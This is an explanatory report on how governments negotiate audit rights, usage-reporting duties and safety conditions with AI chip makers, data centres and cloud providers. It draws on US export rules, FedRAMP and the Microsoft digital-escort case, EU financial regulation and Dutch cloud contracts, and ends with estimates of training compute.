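# How states secure audit rights, usage reporting and safety conditions from suppliers of computing power

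## Who sells computing power, and in what roles a state bargains for it

Computing power for artificial intelligence, usually shortened to compute, is the capacity to carry out the enormous number of calculations needed to train and run AI models. Companies sell it as specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the servers that hold them, or rent it out by the hour from data centres. Governments buy cloud services from these suppliers, provide the land and grid connections that data centres need, put public money into building the centres, and in a few cases decide which foreign buyers may have the chips.

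In any of these dealings, a government can negotiate more than price. It can ask for audit rights, which let it check the supplier's records, systems or premises instead of relying on the supplier's word. It can ask for usage reporting, which requires the supplier to tell the state who used how much compute and when. It can also make supply depend on a safety condition, such as a security measure, a test or a limit on use. The usual model for such bargaining is the oil or mining contract, in which a state deals with one company, or a small group, working a known deposit. With compute, the state deals with a chain of companies, none of which has complete information.

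### One chip, from designer to user

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its GPUs and leaves their manufacture to contractors such as TSMC in Taiwan. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces the routes a chip can take from there. Some end customers buy from the designer, others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, and others buy from resellers, who get their stock from distributors. There are only a few big distributors but many resellers, which are mostly small and spread around the world.

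The chip designer knows much less about buyers further along these routes. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, separates direct customers, who buy from the company, from indirect customers, who buy through them. Nvidia knows its direct customers well (a single one brought in 22% of that year's revenue), but it can only estimate its sales to indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Both groups include cloud providers and AI developers, but public bodies are listed only as indirect customers, so a ministry that wants terms from the chip designer will often have no contract with it.

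Nvidia keeps some control over its chips after it sells them. It writes the firmware, builds a unique cryptographic key into every advanced chip, and is developing software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays. It also has commercial influence. *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business.

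The server builder and the distributor hold the invoices, serial numbers, shipping documents and the buyer's statement of who will use the goods and for what. Most of their control and much of their legal exposure end at delivery. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US export law, a designer or server builder is not liable for a later resale unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. A seller that sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately keep itself ignorant.

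The server then goes into a data centre, whose operator may know little about it. A colocation operator supplies the building, power and cooling, while a tenant owns the machines. The operator knows who signed the lease and how much electricity the tenant draws, but power use is a poor guide to what is in the racks. The Vanguard USA cites the view of the trade publication Tom's Hardware that nobody can work out how many chips a site has from its power consumption alone.

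The cloud provider, which rents out the servers, has the best records in the supply chain. It logs which account used how many chips and for how long, for billing, and it can cut an account off within minutes. It does not normally see the customer's code or data, and it cannot be sure who the customer is, since people can fake names, addresses and payment details. Only the customer knows what the computing was for, and even the customer may be acting for somebody else.

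Some companies hold several of these positions at once. Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade. C4ADS adds that Megaspeed's network of owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed says that it takes its US export obligations "extremely seriously". When one firm is both importer and cloud provider, a state has to ask that firm both where the chips went and who uses them, and the firm may have reasons to slant both answers.

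### Buyer, host, funder, licensor

A state that buys computing power can write its demands into the contract. US federal agencies buy cloud services through FedRAMP, a government-wide programme whose security requirements rise with the sensitivity of the data, and independent assessors check the provider's controls. These terms cover the service the government uses but give it little say over what the provider rents to other customers.

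A host state controls what a data centre needs to operate, including a site, a grid connection and often a tax concession. In Ireland, according to Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure*, larger data centre developments must generate their own renewable power and add enough storage or on-demand generation to match the most they can draw from the network. These conditions concern electricity, not AI, but a host could also make a grid connection conditional on reporting. That duty would cover the whole site, including tenants that never deal with the government.

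A state that funds computing power can attach conditions to its money. The European Union's proposed AI gigafactories, very large publicly backed data centres, would get about a third of their funding from EU agencies and the rest from private investors. Clifford Chance expects the public share to come with rules on governance, reporting and eligibility. Such conditions apply to the project the money pays for, and they probably become harder to enforce once the last instalment has been paid.

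A state acting as licensor decides whether hardware may leave its territory or move from one foreign country to another. The prominent case is the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls. The rule, in force since 19 November, requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

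Almost any government can be a buyer, a host or a funder. Very few can be a licensor of this kind, because a licensor must have jurisdiction over the chip designers or over technology they cannot replace. The United States can play all four roles.

### Contract terms, statutory terms and licence conditions

People often speak of "conditions" on compute suppliers as if these were all one thing. The differences matter as soon as somebody breaks one.

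Clifford Chance lists the points that parties to compute deals now negotiate, among them service credits (money back when the service falls short), rights to terminate, minimum payments, and how far duties in the supply contracts carry over into the customer's contract. One of its partners says that deals like these did not exist 18 to 24 months earlier, so there is no market standard that a state or its supplier can cite in negotiations. A negotiated term generally binds only those who signed it, and they can also waive it. A ministry that contracts with a cloud provider has no claim on the company that runs the data center unless the provider has passed the term on to that company.

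Sometimes a statute dictates part of the contract. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to include rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts with technology suppliers for critical or important functions. The supplier cannot negotiate these rights away. The new US chip rule has a similar requirement. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a duty on exporters to tell each recipient that a later switch to serving restricted customers will need US authorisation. The rule requires a notice rather than a contract term, although a cautious exporter will probably write it into the sales contract.

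A licence condition attaches to a government permission and does not depend on agreement. Public authorities enforce it with fines, prosecutions or the loss of the permission. It can also bind people who were not part of the original deal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the US control applies to later transfers and changes of use even if the chip's present holder took no part in the first sale. The government can also change the terms alone, which an ordinary customer could not do to its supplier's other contracts. For example, data centres already providing large amounts of compute to the restricted companies got 90 days to obtain a licence.

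However, a licence condition is valid only if a statute authorises it, and BIS may have exceeded its legal authority. The agency used to advise that renting out computing capacity falls outside export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority.

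### What a term needs in order to work

Suppose a state gets this usage-reporting clause into an agreement with a cloud provider: "The supplier shall report monthly the computing power it has provided to each customer." The provider could comply by sending a spreadsheet that nobody can check, and if it sent nothing, the state could do little except complain in writing.

A useful term has three parts: a duty, evidence that the supplier performed it, and a consequence if it did not. Here is a version with all of them, drafted for illustration:

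> The supplier shall report each month the verified name of every customer that used more than 100,000 GPU-hours and the hours it used. The supplier shall keep the billing records behind each report for three years and open them to an auditor the state appoints. The supplier shall forfeit 2% of the month's fee for each report that is late or materially wrong.

The reporting threshold is now 100,000 GPU-hours a month. A GPU-hour is one chip rented for one hour, so this is roughly 139 chips running day and night. The threshold keeps small customers out of the reports, but a company that needs 160,000 hours a month could avoid being reported by splitting them between two subsidiaries. A careful drafter would therefore add together the hours of companies under common ownership. A company could still avoid being reported by splitting the work between two cloud providers, because neither provider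 sees the other's bills.

The evidence is the billing record, which is a good choice because the provider already keeps it and needs it to be right to get paid, and because customers would find it very hard to alter. The auditor also matters, because a deceptive supplier can fabricate evidence. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. As Avellar and Grunewald recount the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, while one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

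The remedy in the clause is a fee reduction, which works only if the state pays a fee. A state that funds the supplier would instead hold back the next instalment, one that hosts it might make the grid connection conditional, and one that licenses it would suspend the licence.

Actual terms are often strong in one part and weak in another. In January 2026 the US government allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China on condition that the exporter sold less than half as many there as it had sold in the United States. The duty was very clear, but the evidence of compliance was the exporter's own certificate. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) describes the policy in its subtitle as "Tough Guidelines, Weak Enforcement".

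The November rule enforces two of its own duties better. Chips bound for US-headquartered companies in five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia and Singapore, are exempt from the licence requirement as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An exporter that stops reporting loses the exemption. If a data centre will not hand over information about its customers, Katten interprets the rule as presuming that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The National Law Review gives a milder reading, in which the refusal is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping. On either reading, the exporter wants the sale and so has a reason to obtain the information on the government's behalf.

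### Several states, one building

The operator of a single data centre can owe duties to several governments at once, because each can claim authority on a different basis. The state where the building stands can regulate what happens on its soil under the territorial principle of international law. The state where the operating company has its headquarters can regulate the company's activities abroad under the nationality principle. The United States also bases its authority on the origin of the chips, and applies its export rules to the advanced chips they cover wherever those chips end up.

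These claims overlap a great deal. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States, 537 of which involved another country's government or companies. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the study used as a stand-in for computing capacity. The figures are rough because they rest on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, and projects with no identifiable operator make up 36% of the value. Excluding these projects, the US share is about three quarters.

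Malaysia has drawn nearly US$100 billion in data centre investment since 2021. One company there, Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Megaspeed in Singapore, faces controversy over American chips and alleged Chinese users. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that six days later, after Washington had released its new rule, he told operators to comply with it. He had some reason to do so, because BIS had said that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and had listed import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible responses.

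Johari then narrowed the planned Malaysian law. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), operators will have to declare only GPUs covered by US export controls. As a host state, Malaysia would be using its own law to collect information whose scope the US government sets and could change without asking the Malaysian parliament.

A state can also have a legal claim over a data centre without controlling it. Richardson and colleagues argue that control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. Malaysia was short of the most basic requirement, information, as Johari's ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, a local analyst at MBSB Research, found this understandable because no rule had required operators to disclose those details and most had signed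 confidentiality agreements with their clients. The US deadline for existing services falls around mid-February 2027, and the Malaysian government expects to put its data centre bill before parliament sometime that year.

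## Audit rights

An audit right could let Malaysia's trade ministry find out for itself which Chinese customers the country's data centres serve. Such a right can include questioning the supplier's staff and examining its records, systems and premises.

To be usable, an audit right must specify who may inspect, what they may see, when they may visit, how much notice they must give and who pays. Drafters usually take care over the first two, but the other terms can also weaken the right. Even a clause that promises "full access" gives the state very little if the provider can insist on sixty days' notice, limit visits to one every two years and charge for its engineers' time.

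### Forms of audit, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a ministry's contract allows only vetted staff to administer the servers that hold its data, and the ministry wants to know whether the provider complies.

The weakest check is an assurance report. The provider hires an accounting or security firm to test its controls against a published standard, and sends the same report to every customer that asks. The usual one for cloud providers is SOC 2, a format set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type II report covers how they worked over a period of months. The ministry would learn that the provider has a vetting procedure and that the cases in the auditor's sample followed it, but not who administers the ministry's own servers.

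A right of access to records lets the ministry ask for the list of administrator accounts, the vetting file for each and the logs of its activity. The provider still chooses how to produce them, and the ministry can easily overlook a missing file. In a remote inspection, the auditor gets a live view, for instance through a read-only account on the administrators' console, and decides what to open next.

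An on-site inspection also lets an auditor examine the machines and question staff, for example by sitting beside an administrator and asking who gives the instructions. If the inspection is unannounced, the supplier does not have days to brief its staff or, as US prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, set out replicas of missing servers.

Auditors have more freedom to choose what to inspect further along this scale, but their audits are not always more useful. For example, encryption between two servers is a matter of software, so an auditor can check it better by spending a week with the provider's logs and configuration files than by making repeated surprise visits.

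Buyers often accept a certificate in place of an audit. A certifier decides on behalf of all buyers whether a product meets a general standard, and the certificate remains valid until it expires or is withdrawn. An audit lets one customer check whether a provider is complying with a particular contract. A provider can hold every available certificate and still break a promise that appears only in its contract with a ministry.

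### The US defence clauses and FedRAMP

The US Defense Department buys cloud services under subpart 239.76 of DFARS, its supplement to the federal procurement rules. The unit that wants a service must specify what it needs to support audits and inspections, including system-wide searches. Contracting officers should generally buy on commercial terms, including the provider's own terms of service, where these fit federal law and the department's needs. They may award a contract only to a provider with a provisional authorisation from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the department's IT agency. The department's chief information officer can waive this requirement, and a private cloud run from government premises can get its authorisation after the award but before use.

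The audit right comes from a standard clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, *Cloud Computing Services* (2023). Under paragraph (i)(3), the contractor must give the government or its representatives access to government data, to the staff who perform the contract, and to any facility that holds the data, for audits, investigations and inspections. After a cyber incident, the contractor must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and, on request, provide any information or equipment needed for forensic analysis. Paragraph (l), a flow-down provision, requires the contractor to put the same clause into every subcontract that may involve cloud services.

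This is a strong right on paper. It covers on-site inspection and interviews, and the clause sets no notice period. But the clause sets no frequency either, so nobody has a duty to inspect. The right also covers only the government's own business, so an official could not use it to find out what another customer was training on the provider's other servers.

In practice the department, like the civilian agencies, relies heavily on authorisation. FedRAMP lets agencies reuse a single security review. The provider hires and pays the outside firm that assesses it. A former official of the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, compared this to a restaurant paying for its own health inspector. The GSA sees no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

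In March 2026 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, used internal documents to reconstruct one such review, of GCC High, a Microsoft suite of cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it, and FedRAMP began its own review that April. The reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data is encrypted and decrypted as it moves between servers, starting with email alone, but never got the detail they wanted. FedRAMP stopped the review in October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions. A second team started again in 2024, reviewed two of the many services, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a cover report on the deficiencies, largely because agencies had been free to deploy it during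 the review and several now depended on it.

According to a former reviewer, two assessors paid by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos, which recommended the product, denies that it would sign off on something it could not fully vet. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence what they would not put in an official report, which suggests that it did not fully trust the reports. The programme now has about two dozen employees, and the GSA says FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk for themselves.

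### The terms that European banks must obtain

The EU secured its audit rights through the cloud providers' customers. Articles 28 to 30 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act set out what banks and other financial firms must do.

Article 28 leaves the firm fully responsible for whatever it outsources. The firm must keep a register of its technology contracts and decide in advance, based on risk, which areas it will audit and how often. If the service is technically complex, the firm must make sure its auditors have the necessary skills, whether they are internal, external or from a pool shared with others. Article 29 requires the firm to consider, before signing a contract, how hard the provider would be to replace and whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop the firm or its supervisor from monitoring the service.

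Article 30 requires the contract to give "unrestricted" rights of access, inspection and audit to the firm, an auditor it appoints and the financial supervisor. All three may copy relevant documents on site, and the provider may not use its other agreements or internal policies to impede them. The contract must also cover the scope, procedure and frequency of inspections. If an inspection would affect other clients' rights, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. The smallest firms may leave the checking to an independent third party that the provider appoints.

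A supplementary regulation that the European Commission adopted in 2024 lets firms exercise these rights through a pooled audit, in which several customers of one provider send a single team. Firms may also use certificates and the provider's own audit reports, but they may not rely on these alone over time, and they must keep the right to audit the provider themselves.

Supervisors can also inspect some providers directly. The European supervisory authorities designate the technology providers on which the financial sector as a whole depends, and in November 2025 they named 19, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. One authority acts as lead overseer for each provider and may enter its business premises. The overseer must give reasonable notice, except in an emergency or when notice would defeat the purpose of the inspection. Outside the EU, it may inspect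 only if the provider consents and the host country does not object.

This design is efficient for a state because the supervisor gains access under every contract of this kind without being a party to any of them. Cloud providers accept the clause because they would lose the banks as customers if they refused. But the right covers only services that support a bank's functions, so it does not apply to a company that rents GPUs to an AI developer. A government that wanted to copy the method for compute would need a group of customers that it already regulates and that suppliers cannot risk losing.

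### What the Dutch government negotiated, and what it changed

The Dutch central government had to negotiate for its audit right. Its buying unit, SLM Rijk, is part of the Ministry of Justice and Security and deals with the big American cloud companies for the ministries and agencies. In 2018 it commissioned a data protection impact assessment of Microsoft Office, which is an analysis of privacy risks under EU law. The assessors identified eight risks. Office was sending data about how officials used it to a database in the United States, in breach of EU privacy law. In July 2019 the two responsible ministers told the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of parliament, that Microsoft had changed the product under an improvement plan and signed additional terms in May.

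The terms limit the purposes for which Microsoft may use the state's data, and prohibit profiling, advertising and market research without written instructions. Rijksoverheid's *Memo* (2019), a government summary of the deal, reports that SLM appoints an independent auditor, to whom Microsoft must open the systems that process the data, the relevant facilities and the supporting documents. The audits are yearly, and the ministers promised to publish a summary of each. Unlike a FedRAMP assessor, this auditor is appointed by the customer. The terms are in the top-level agreement with Microsoft, where no ministry can weaken them, and since May 2019 they have applied automatically to every body that buys under it.

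*New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019), by Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the follow-up assessments, reports that Microsoft reduced the purposes for which it processed the data from eight, including any it considered compatible with the others, to three. Microsoft also gave administrators a setting to reduce the data that Office sends back. It offered this setting to business customers worldwide, but the contract terms remained exclusive to the Dutch government. The consultants also found that at least three of the iPhone apps were sending usage data to an American marketing company that specialises in predicting people's behaviour. SLM advised officials not to use the mobile apps for the time being.

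These discoveries came from running the software and analysing its data traffic, which a customer can do on its own devices. There is less evidence about the audits. A memo by SLM (2024) confirms that they take place every year but gives none of their findings. It also mentions a separate study, in which an outside auditor found that Microsoft had all the relevant controls in the government's security baseline in place. This could mean that five years of supervision worked or that the check was shallow.

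Assessment followed by negotiation has continued to produce changes. Privacy Company's *New DPIA and DTIA on AWS for the Dutch government* reports that the talks led to measures against seven high risks at Amazon Web Services (AWS). Writing for Microsoft in May 2026, Kimmijser (2026) reported in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that the company had removed or reduced four high risks in its AI assistant. According to Tarre (2026) in *Dutch review clears Google Cloud for public sector use*, SLM cleared Google Cloud that summer on the condition that agencies apply the recommended measures.

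In *Het Rijk in de cloud* (2025), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) counted 1,588 cloud services in use in the Dutch central government. For 411 of them, the ministries did not know whether the service ran on a public cloud. The court also examined three important contracts, testing each safeguard, including the right to audit, both on paper and in practice. It concluded that the ministries had no complete overview of their own contract terms, which were scattered over several agreements that few officials knew well.

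Resellers make audit rights harder to secure. The health ministry's registration agency, for example, reaches AWS through a main contractor and a subcontractor. A policy review sent to the Tweede Kamer in October 2024 warned that resellers and software suppliers might not adopt the centrally negotiated terms, in which case the protections would not apply. Ministries are also free to ignore SLM's framework agreements. Before signing, the registration agency visited the site to check whether the promised security measures existed and commissioned tests for weaknesses, which the court held up as an example.

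### Suppliers' objections and the available replies

Cloud providers object to individual audits partly because there would be so many. If 2,000 banks and insurers used one provider and each sent a team for two days a year, the provider would host about eleven teams every day, all needing escorts and engineers and most asking the same questions. A pooled audit largely solves this problem. It also spreads the cost, so a small agency can take part in an inspection that it could not staff alone. However, the members share one list of questions, so a ministry with a concern that the others don't share, such as the nationality of the administrators, may find that there is no time for it in the pooled audit.

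The objection about shared servers is harder to answer. One physical machine may hold several customers' work, and an auditor with a live view of the management system could see their names, their usage and perhaps their data. Letting every customer inspect would reduce security for all of them. One option is an accredited auditor, bound to secrecy, who can see everything but reports only whether the provider met the term. Another is a supervisor that inspects on behalf of many customers, like the EU's lead overseers, and has legal powers and no commercial interest in what it sees. In both cases the customer again relies on someone else's account. That account is more reliable than the supplier's, but much depends on who pays the inspector and who chose the questions.

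Microsoft raised two further objections in the GCC High dispute. Its liaison, John Bergin, told ProPublica that FedRAMP had never set a standard for the diagrams it wanted, so Microsoft's submissions always lacked something. Members of the FedRAMP team answered that Amazon and Google routinely supplied that level of detail. FedRAMP had also given Microsoft a template, but only after the dispute began. Bergin also argued that an agency that approves the assessors should accept their findings. He had a point about procedure, and FedRAMP did eventually put Kratos on a corrective plan. But if the assessors really had admitted in private that they could not see enough, their findings gave FedRAMP no reason to stop asking Microsoft for more detail.

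### The digital escorts

*A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, July 2025) revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. To get around this rule, Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who worked in the system on the foreign engineers' instructions. Some escorts were former soldiers with little coding experience who were paid barely more than the minimum wage. One escort told the reporters, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that if a harmful script had an innocent name, the escorts would have no idea.

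Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the arrangement and that the government had approved it. In August ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company had submitted to DISA, dated 28 February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, several paragraphs headed "Escorted Access" explain that when unscreened personnel ask for access, a screened operator escorts them. The plan does not mention China or foreign engineers, or say that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company. The sentence about unscreened personnel was true, but a reader at DISA could easily have taken it to mean new American employees whose background checks were still under way.

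DISA accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, said the failure happened because nobody asked Microsoft the perfect question. The assessor, Kratos, did not correct the failure. It describes its task as determining whether the provider has documented its controls accurately, and an assessor with that task can pass a control whose description is accurate but incomplete. Microsoft says that it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its staff knew that the unscreened personnel could be foreigners.

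The department's own clause might have worked better, because paragraph (i)(3) would have let an official interview a few escorts and ask who told them what to type. Other terms did not address the problem. Paragraph (b)(3), for example, keeps government data in the United States, but the data can stay there while somebody in China directs the work on it.

Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, pointed to audit logs as a safeguard. A log helps only if it records the right person and somebody reads it. The rules the Pentagon issued that September suggest that this had been a weakness. ProPublica reported that logs must now identify both the escort and the escorted engineer, with country of origin, and record the commands they executed. Escorts must be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and the foreign staff they supervise may not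 come from adversarial countries.

By then Microsoft had stopped using engineers in China for this work. The Pentagon had opened an investigation and sent the company a letter documenting what Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, as ProPublica reported, called a "breach of trust". Hegseth also ordered a third-party audit of the escort programme.

The new rules are in the department's cloud security guide. The standard clause binds a contractor to the version of the guide in force when the department issued the solicitation, unless the contracting officer authorises another. Read literally, the clause keeps a contract that went to tender before September 2025 under the old guide until the officer authorises the new one. Congress addressed this in the defence policy law that President Trump signed in December. According to GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, Section 1692 bars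 citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated adversaries from the department's cloud systems, even under American supervision, and orders a review of all existing cloud contracts. ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* adds that the secretary had to brief Congress by June 2026 and must then do so every year for three years. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked what had become of the investigation and the audit.

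The same law also works slightly in the other direction. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a section that sets mandatory deadlines for the officials who approve cloud services. These deadlines leave officials less time to work out what to ask.

ProPublica found that Microsoft also used escorted foreign engineers outside defence, in GCC, its cloud for civilian agencies. Microsoft used them in GCC High too. Justice Department officials learned of this from the press, according to one employee, although Microsoft says it told the department before 2020. In each of these systems, reporters discovered the practice by talking to people who did the work, which is roughly what an on-site auditor does.

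### What a visitor to a data centre can learn

Suppose that Malaysia obtained the strongest right on the scale and sent an inspector, unannounced, into a data centre in Johor.

The inspector could count the racks, read the model and serial number off each server, and compare them with the import papers. A meter on the rack would expose a replica that doesn't work, since working AI servers draw a lot of power and give it off as heat. The cabling would help show what the machines are for, since thousands of GPUs joined by very fast links suggest a cluster for training or running large models, while loosely connected machines suit smaller, separate jobs. The inspector could also ask which tenant rents which part of the hall and who holds the keys.

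An inspector could not tell by looking what work the chips were doing, because a GPU that is training a chatbot looks and sounds the same as one that is simulating the weather. The management software shows how busy each chip is, how much memory it uses and how much traffic passes between machines, and weeks of these records would give some hints. A large training run keeps thousands of chips working in step for days, and they tend to pause together when the system saves its progress. The load on a service that answers the public rises and falls with its users' day. An inspector who had records of both could probably tell them apart, unless the operator added dummy work to disguise the pattern.

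Neither kind of record would show what the model was for. To learn that, the inspector would need the customer's code and data, which the cloud provider does not normally see. Some recent chips can keep data encrypted even during processing, so the provider could not read it.

The site an inspector visits may also not hold the usage records. If the operator supplies only space and power, its tenant has those records and may keep them in another country. An inspector in Johor could confirm that every chip in a rack was genuine and running without learning whether the user was in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen.

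## Usage reporting

A usage-reporting duty would require the tenant in Johor to send some of its records to the state at regular intervals, whether or not an inspector visits.

A report can cover a customer's identity, spending, chip-hours and the purpose of its computing. A cloud provider can report spending and chip-hours exactly, but it is often unsure of the customer's identity and can mostly only guess at the purpose.

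### What a provider records and what it cannot see

Spending is the easiest item to report because the provider has the invoice, but it is a poor measure of how much computing power the customer used. A customer who pays $1 million gets 500,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour but only 250,000 at $4, and the price depends on the chip, the discount and the length of the commitment. The bill may also include storage and data traffic. Spending figures are more useful as a check on the other items, because a provider that under-reports chip-hours will appear to charge unusually high prices unless it also falsifies its accounts.

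To report chip-hours, the provider can use its billing logs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them, found that providers meter on-demand machines by the second or the hour, and reserved machines by the day or the month. A reserved cluster therefore costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so the bill shows only how much the customer could have computed. The provider can estimate actual use more closely from its monitoring data on power draw, network traffic and, at some providers, how hard each chip is working.

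Providers are less certain of their customers' identity. When the US Commerce Department asked in 2021 what providers collected at sign-up, commenters replied that there was no uniform set of data, though most providers required an email address and a payment method, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A customer is unlikely to be able to rent 10,000 chips with only those, but even a provider with a signed contract may not know who owns the customer. Avellar and Grunewald describe a stricter know-your-customer check, which chip sellers would run on high-risk buyers and a cloud provider could copy. The seller would collect the buyer's registration number, the owners at each level and their shareholdings, and the directors' names, then screen them all against US sanctions and export lists. Commercial software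 can do the screening, but it can miss an owner whose name is not in its data. A customer may also resell its hours, in which case the provider knows only the reseller.

To report what a customer's job is for, a provider has to rely on the customer's own declaration and whatever it can infer from the behaviour of the machines. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that were 95% accurate at identifying which of ten designs an AI workload used. However, researchers in such studies mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial data centre offers, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider with 20,000 large jobs a year would mislabel about 1,000 of them, and some of those mistakes could get an innocent customer reported to a regulator.

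A classifier may detect that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the model is for translating novels or designing pathogens. To find out, the provider would have to read the customer's code and data, which its terms of service forbid unless the law or system maintenance requires it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the declared use with the customer's line of business, which would raise questions about a small biology laboratory with enormous computing needs, for example. They rate this method low because a front company can choose a line of business that fits.

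Heim and colleagues describe a possible way around the problem. Some chips contain a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify one fact about a computation, such as that the customer ran a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. In 2024 they judged that nobody had fully validated the technique in commercial use.

### From chip-hours to operations

Rules on AI training usually set their thresholds in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications, so somebody has to convert the hours. The formula that Avellar and Grunewald use is

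compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Peak operations per second is the chip's theoretical top speed. Utilisation is the share of that speed the customer achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), can perform at most 10¹⁹ operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, it could perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% utilisation, the customer would have used about 3.1 × 10²⁵.

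The threshold in the US plans of 2023 and 2024 was 10²⁶ operations. A customer with 10,000 chips stays below it at any utilisation, but whether a customer with 30,000 chips exceeds it depends on the utilisation assumed.

| Utilisation assumed | 10,000 chips, 90 days | 30,000 chips, 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |
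| 60% | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 100% | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

The larger customer crosses the reporting threshold at about 43% of peak performance. If the rule lets the provider assume 40%, the provider never reports that customer, although the customer's actual figure may well have been higher. The provider's monitoring software may not show the actual figure, because "utilisation" on a common dashboard is the share of time in which the chip was doing anything at all. A chip can show 100% utilisation while running at less than half its peak.

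The peak figure also needs a definition, because a chip runs faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and AI chips often multiply and add in a single step, which a drafter could count as one operation or two. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the formula gives about 38,000, so they presumably assumed a lower peak.

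A state could avoid most of these arguments by having providers report chip models and chip-hours, and doing the conversion itself. It could presume full utilisation unless the customer produces logs showing less. About 13,000 such chips running for 90 days would then trigger a report. Some customers whose actual use was far below the threshold would have to report, but the burden of proof would fall on the party with the evidence.

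The result is still only an upper limit on the size of any one training run, because a customer that used 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations may have trained one very large model or a dozen smaller ones.

### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Providers already keep most of these records, so a state could rely on them for much of the monitoring. Heim and colleagues set out the full argument in 2024, building on a know-your-customer scheme for large-scale compute that two of them, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, had outlined the year before. They note that training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, and that AI developers often rent them because few can afford to build at that scale. The state therefore deals with only a few suppliers, each with only a few customers large enough to matter.

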